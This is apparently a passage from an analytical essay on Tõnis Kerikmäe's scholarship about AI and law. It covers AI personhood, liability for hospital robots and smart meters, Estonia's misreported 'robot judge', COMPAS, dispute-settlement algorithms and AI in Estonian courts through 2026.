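Legal personhood is also harder to apply to AI than to companies. Brakel points out that a system can turn into thousands of near-identical copies overnight, and it is unclear which copy would owe a debt. It is also unknown whether a fine would deter an AI system as it deters a person. The safety argument has the same weakness, because it assumes that a system would value what property can buy and fear court penalties. If that assumption is wrong, the law will have given a dangerous system money and standing to sue.

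Brakel goes too far in claiming that every corporate decision can be traced to an identifiable human director. Large companies often cause harm through many small decisions by different people, which is one reason they are hard to prosecute. AI would make an existing problem worse rather than create a new one.

The dispute has now reached politics. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, while admitting that AI acting on its own judgement carried real risks. Legislators in several US states, by contrast, have sought to prohibit AI personhood. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV insists that accountability stay with those who design and deploy AI. In a US poll that June, 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, and only 11% thought that advanced systems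 should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The 2020 paper's judgement that humans were not ready still looks right, at least for American voters.

### Hospital robots and electricity meters

In most practical cases, the difficulty is dividing responsibility among several people and companies, and the machine's own legal status hardly matters. *Developing autonomous robotic transport systems for hospitals and medical facilities* (Kerikmäe, Kajander and colleagues, 2023) deals with the legal challenges of one such system. TalTech's library lists the article under medical devices, sensors, cybersecurity and self-organising systems, among other subjects.

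The first of these subjects matters because different rules apply to different robots. EU law classifies a medical device by its manufacturer's intended purpose, so a robot that carries laundry is probably machinery, while one that plays a part in treatment may be a medical device. This distinction became more important when the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. According to Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026), the amendments exempt machinery but not medical devices, although makers of high-risk AI built into regulated products now have until August 2028 to comply.

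Sensors raise a question of privacy, since a robot that uses cameras to find its way through a hospital ward may record patients. The hospital will normally be responsible for that data because it decides why and how to use it. Robots that organise themselves as a group create a problem of proof, because a collision may result from how several machines responded to one another.

Suppose an attacker takes control of a hospital's delivery robot and it knocks over a patient. The hospital has security duties of its own under the EU's network security directive, and *The Cost of a Hacker's Attack* describes how these duties complement the requirements for the devices it buys. If the hospital neglected its duties, the patient may have a claim against it for fault. The patient has a better claim against the manufacturer if the robot was poorly secured. Under the new product liability directive,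 weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and the attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The attacker is also liable, but the patient may never find out who it was.

Electricity grids present a different problem, because the harm may lie in what a company learns about a household. Smart meters record a household's electricity consumption in fine detail. From the total alone, a machine-learning method called non-intrusive load monitoring can work out which appliances are running, and so perhaps when the residents sleep or go away. *Pitfalls of Machine Learning Methods in Smart Grids* (Antonov, Häring and colleagues, 2021), which Kerikmäe co-wrote with five others, examines what this means for "prosumers", who both use and produce electricity.

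The paper collected prosumers' concerns about the meters and the analysis of their data from the technical literature and examined them under EU rules. The concerns fell under data protection, privacy and cybersecurity. For each concern, a table shows prosumers, utilities, and providers of technology and energy services which areas need more attention.

The GDPR places the main responsibility for personal data on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process them. This will often be the utility, but an energy service provider that analyses the readings for its own purposes is also a controller. A household that suffers damage from unlawful processing can claim compensation from the controller, unless the controller proves that it was not in any way responsible. If several companies share responsibility for the same damage, the household can claim the full amount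 from any of them.

Responsibility is less clear when the algorithm helps run the grid and a bad prediction contributes to a power cut. The fault may lie in the meter data, the model's training or the operator's decision to rely on the model. *Being Accountable is Smart* (2024) finds the AI Act inadequate on accountability for such services. It proposes checking each phase of a service's life cycle for accountability risks and adding further EU rules to fill the gaps.

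## AI in courts, legal work and legal education

In March 2019 the US magazine *WIRED* reported that Estonia was designing a robot judge, software that would decide small claims without a human judge. The story spread quickly. That June, *Am fost acasă la primul judecător-robot al lumii!* (Archip, 2019) described a visit to "the world's first robot judge" in a Romanian newspaper. Kerikmäe was among the Estonians who answered questions for the article. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* also treated the project as real.

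The Estonian Ministry of Justice issued an official denial almost three years later, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). It called the *WIRED* article misleading and said the Estonian public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition for one. Kerikmäe made the same correction in a spring 2023 interview with TalTech, saying that Estonia had no robot judge and that the talk had been about fast-track payment orders.

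### Payment orders

A creditor applies online for a payment order of up to 8,000 euros. One department of Pärnu County Court handles all the applications. Its system generates a payment proposal and sends it to the debtor, who normally has 15 days to object. If the debtor objects, the fast-track procedure ends and the creditor may have to file an ordinary lawsuit. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce like a judgment. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), people still check whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the debtor properly received the documents.

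The payment-order procedure is much easier to automate than a disputed case because nobody weighs evidence. The order depends on whether a deadline passed without an objection, which software can check. In a disputed case, the court may have to decide which witness to believe or what a vague contract term means. The number of applications also makes automation attractive. Luha, an analyst at the Ministry of Justice, counted 39,423 payment-order matters in the county courts in 2019, compared with 32,668 civil matters.

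Kerikmäe's explanation was a little too reassuring. He said the decisions had already been made and algorithms only sped up the payments, giving child benefit and parking fines as examples. But in a payment-order case no judge has examined whether the debt exists. A debtor may stay silent because the letter went to an old address or because they did not understand it. According to the headline of the Romanian article, people contest only 10% of cases, but that does not show that the other 90% owed the money.

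He also insisted that such technology was automation rather than AI. He credited automation with cutting the average length of Estonian civil proceedings from 156 to 99 days in five years, although other changes in the courts may have contributed.

### COMPAS and the limits of prediction

Kerikmäe's main cautionary example of AI in courts was COMPAS, a US program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges have used its scores when deciding on release and sentences. He told TalTech that the program relied on biased data and that Black and Latino defendants got worse treatment as a result. He thought such cases had reduced enthusiasm for the technology in democratic countries.

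The best-known evidence comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had rated as higher risk 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that the scores predicted equally well for both groups, since about six in ten of those rated higher risk in each group reoffended.

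Both descriptions of the data were right. Researchers soon proved that if two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score cannot pass both tests of fairness at once. Kerikmäe's phrase "biased data" therefore covers only part of the problem. Data can be biased, for instance because police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, but even with perfect records somebody would have to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

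He was also wary of software that predicts what courts will do. A Latvian initiative sought to let judges use predictions of what a case would cost. Kerikmäe feared that judges might hesitate to rule against the state if they saw a large predicted payout. He rejected a French proposal to have AI scrutinise judges' decisions, because courts must be independent and only a higher court may review a judgment.

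Kerikmäe mentioned a 2004 experiment in which, by his account, AI and a group of people read 628 US Supreme Court cases and had to decide them, and the AI did better. In the actual experiment, researchers used 628 past decisions to build a statistical model, which then correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes in the court's 2002 term, compared with 59% for legal experts. This supports his caution better than his own version does, because the model predicted how the justices would vote, and even an accurate prediction doesn't give the losing party a reason for the decision.

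### Could a machine do justice?

In *Frontiers in AI Judiciary* (2023), Kerikmäe, Ondrej Hamuľák (a co-author of the personhood article) and the Slovak legal scholar Tomáš Gábriš responded to developments in Chinese courts by comparing Western and Eastern legal methods. They argued that Western legal thinking leans towards post-positivism, which seems incompatible with leaving legal decisions entirely to AI.

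Legal positivism is the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what parliament enacted, not on whether the law is just. Post-positivism is a loose name for later theories according to which the law also contains principles, such as fairness and human dignity, that judges have to weigh.

The usual illustration is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance because nobody should profit from their own wrong. If law consists only of enacted rules, a machine could read the statute, check the will and award him the property. A post-positivist judge has to recognise that the rule produces an intolerable result and then justify departing from it.

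The authors suggested that China's more pragmatic approach to decision-making might be closer to a new "technological legal positivism". They had reservations only about using AI for the decision itself, and still wanted to use it elsewhere in law and the courts.

The link between positivism and machines is weaker than this contrast implies. H. L. A. Hart, the leading English positivist, held that judges must use discretion where a rule's application is unclear, so a positivist can also oppose robot judges. The contrast between regions also needs qualifying, because China's Supreme People's Court declared in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide cases in their place.

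Software can also now handle principles fairly well. A current language model can easily identify the problem in *Riggs* and write a respectable judgment on it. If the case against robot judges depends on their inability to do this, it weakens as models improve.

Paar (2026), a legal researcher at the University of Graz, argues that AI and judging are structurally incompatible in ways that no amount of improvement will remove. To accommodate AI judges, a society would have to radically rethink the judiciary's role in a democracy, and so law itself. This is a firmer basis for Kerikmäe's conclusion, because people obey a court partly because of who decides and how, not only because the decision is good. Payment orders are a partial exception, but a debtor can leave that procedure just by objecting.

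### Lawyers and their competitors

Kerikmäe was more enthusiastic about AI in lawyers' offices. In Research in Estonia's January 2024 interview *Professor*, he said that technology would amplify the human role in legal work and the administration of justice rather than remove it. He expected software that would find solutions in simple cases and save time and money, rather than robot judges. He also expected firms to analyse rules and earlier cases faster and to automate their scheduling and billing.

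Kerikmäe thought lawyers had to learn the technology to stay in business. He said the old-school lawyer was "not yet on their deathbed" but "already slightly ill". He supported this partly with a figure for the legal technology market of 900 billion by 2025, without naming a currency. That figure is hard to believe because it is roughly the size of the whole market for legal services, of which technology is a small part.

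Kerikmäe held that AI may suggest and show alternatives but should not tell any human what to do. It could find similar cases for a lawyer, analyse the arguments and explain which rules to apply and in what order. For people without a lawyer, he imagined a state-controlled system that would help them draft an official appeal and send it to the right authority. This may be the most valuable use he proposed, since many of them would otherwise get no help.

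He discussed the risks again at an open TalTech seminar called "What is Legal Tech, and Can Anyone Offer Legal Services in the AI Era?", held in December (2024 at the latest). He said that inaccurate or biased data could do serious harm if the technology advanced too quickly, and that AI threatened hourly billing, on which many large firms rely. In the 2023 interview, he had criticised US software that uses past results to pick a firm's best lawyer for each case, because young lawyers would never get a chance.

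TalTech's account of the seminar doesn't record a direct answer from him to the question in the title. He pointed out that Deloitte, PwC and Ernst & Young already had legal technology divisions that reduced demand for traditional firms, and he expected start-ups to welcome the changes more readily than large law firms did. In Estonia, people without a law degree may already give ordinary legal advice, though representing someone else in court normally requires a master's degree in law. The question of who pays when an AI system gives wrong advice matters more in practice, but he seems not to have discussed it at the seminar.

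### Teaching and the Legal Lab

Kerikmäe complained at the seminar that Estonian legal education was conservative and so strictly regulated that new technology was hard to fit in. He wanted law graduates who also understood computing. He said in 2023 that TalTech was the only place in Estonia that prioritized combining law and technology, and that every law course there had a technology component. He also promoted legal design, which uses symbols and pictograms to make rules easier to understand. In early 2024, his department was considering working with the government to translate legal jargon for the public.

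Kerikmäe was chief strategist at the TalTech Legal Lab. According to his department's TalTech report for 2021, the lab had already delivered training, legal opinions and forums. In January 2024 he said that his department and the lab were writing a manual for Meta with the National University of Singapore. The manual would explain how countries could offer public services in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that Meta was promoting.

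FutureLaw, a legal technology conference in Tallinn that TalTech helped to organise, began in 2023. Its third edition, in May 2025, drew more than 500 participants. The programme for that edition lists Kerikmäe, who died two months later, for the opening remarks and for a panel on bringing legal technology into the curriculum.

### Algorithms for settling disputes

Kerikmäe also led TalTech's part in CREA2, an EU project on "equitative algorithms" for resolving conflicts. The project applied game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to disputes over inheritance and the division of assets. According to TalTech, it took part from June 2022 to May 2024.

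The classic Adjusted Winner algorithm can help with such disputes. For example, if Anna and Mart inherit a house, a boat and some paintings, each divides 100 points among the items.

| | Anna's points | Mart's points |
|---|---|---|
| House | 60 | 50 |
| Boat | 10 | 40 |
| Paintings | 30 | 10 |

Each item first goes to whoever values it more. Anna gets the house and the paintings, worth 90 points to her, and Mart gets the boat, worth 40 to him. To even this out, Anna gives up a share *x* of the house, the item on which their valuations are proportionally closest. Solving 90 − 60*x* = 40 + 50*x* gives *x* ≈ 0.45. Mart receives 45% of the house, perhaps as money, and each ends up with about 63 points by their own valuation, more than half the total.

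The method does not determine who the heirs are or whether the will is valid. It also relies on honest valuations, and Mart could gain by misstating his if he knew Anna's. CREA2 avoided some legal difficulty by setting aside each country's mandatory rules and covering only the rights that people are free to bargain over. The method fits Kerikmäe's view of AI as an assistant, since the software proposes a division and the parties decide whether to accept it.

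According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, CREA2 aimed to provide a conversational interface, certify agreements on a blockchain and involve more than 150 lawyers, 30 notaries and 50 mediators. The documented results are more modest: a platform, which the partners presented at a closing conference in Brussels in May 2024, and a book, *CREAting Digital Justice*, which three researchers published in December 2025. Neither the conference nor the book shows that the software has settled many real disputes. The website of the successor, CREA III, repeats the target numbers for lawyers, notaries and mediators.

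That successor project ran from November 2024 to October 2026, so Kerikmäe died before it was half over. His colleague Hoffmann lists himself as its principal investigator at TalTech and also lists a project on digital tools for access to justice that he shared with Kerikmäe. The autumn 2025 issue of *Acta Baltica Historiae et Philosophiae Scientiarum*, which appeared after Kerikmäe's death, includes an article on game theory and the regulation of technology that he wrote with Gábriš and Hamuľák.

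### Estonian courts in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Kerikmäe said that nothing definite could happen with AI in courts until Europe had adopted its rules. This was already wrong for support tasks, because the Ministry of Justice had been developing machine-learning tools for transcription and anonymisation in early 2022. More broadly, he expected AI to assist judges without replacing them, which fits what the Blavatnik School of Government found in March 2026.

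| Task | Position in March 2026 | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | In use nationwide, with about 92% accuracy | Clerks correct the text |
| Removing personal data from judgments | In use | Staff have had to check for errors |
| Payment orders | Partly automated | Staff check jurisdiction and delivery |
| Labelling and searching court documents | Pilot project | Staff ask questions in ordinary language |
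| Analysing evidence and drafting decisions in standard cases | Planned under a programme running to 2030 | Judges keep final responsibility |

At FutureLaw 2025, Chief Justice Villu Kõve said he hoped AI would help judges grasp very large cases, find the relevant evidence among thousands of files and get an overview of unfamiliar legislation, according to Riigikohus' *Arutelu* (2025). Astrid Asi, the chief prosecutor and a former judge, said debt disputes are mostly fairly standard, but custody cases are much harder to resolve with a single model. Pēteris Zilgalvis, a judge at the EU's General Court, wanted judges to understand the risks and stay in charge.

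The AI Act treats systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, but not those that only do administrative work such as transcription. Estonia has no binding rules of its own on AI in courts. Judges do not have to disclose that they used AI, but they must still give reasons for their judgments.

Judges may not keep the final decision in practice. A judge with a heavy caseload may sign a well-written draft without thinking the case through, and the judgment will look the same either way. The 2019 study's rule that a human must make the final review has the same weakness. Training would help, but in March 2026 Estonia still had no systematic AI training for judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers. Viljar Peep, who manages the justice ministry's judicial reform project, admitted in July 2025 that nobody knows how much they already rely on public chatbots.
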